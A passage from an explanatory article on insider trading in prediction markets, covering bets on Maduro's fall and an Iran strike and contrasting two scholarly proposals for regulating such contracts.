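The famous cases didn't make prices much more accurate either. Bets on Maduro's fall had no noticeable effect on the price, and the Iran contract implied only a 17% chance of a strike about an hour before the news. Moving the price would be worse when a bet is based on a military secret, because it could help reveal the secret. When one suspicious account bet on the Iran strike, two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. Iran's intelligence services could have seen the same trades, as could any AI forecaster that reads market prices and publishes its forecasts.

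Macey and Enriques would therefore leave lawful traders alone and stop exchanges from listing corruption-prone contracts. They compare this to British life insurance law, which since 1774 has voided policies on strangers' lives because the buyer would gain from the death and lose nothing by it. The furniture shop that promised refunds would pass such a test because it loses money if the local team wins. Macey and Enriques would also allow contracts on interest rate decisions, even though only a small committee votes on rates, because businesses want to hedge that risk.

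Mitts and Ofir doubt that rules about particular contracts can work, because exchanges can invent an unlimited number of contracts and insiders can switch to any that the rules don't cover. They would regulate the platforms and extend traders' duties of confidentiality. A ban on pitch contracts stops a pitcher from rigging his next throw for money, but it doesn't stop a soldier from betting on a raid he can't prevent. A duty of confidentiality covers the soldier but not the pitcher, who hasn't stolen anyone's secret.
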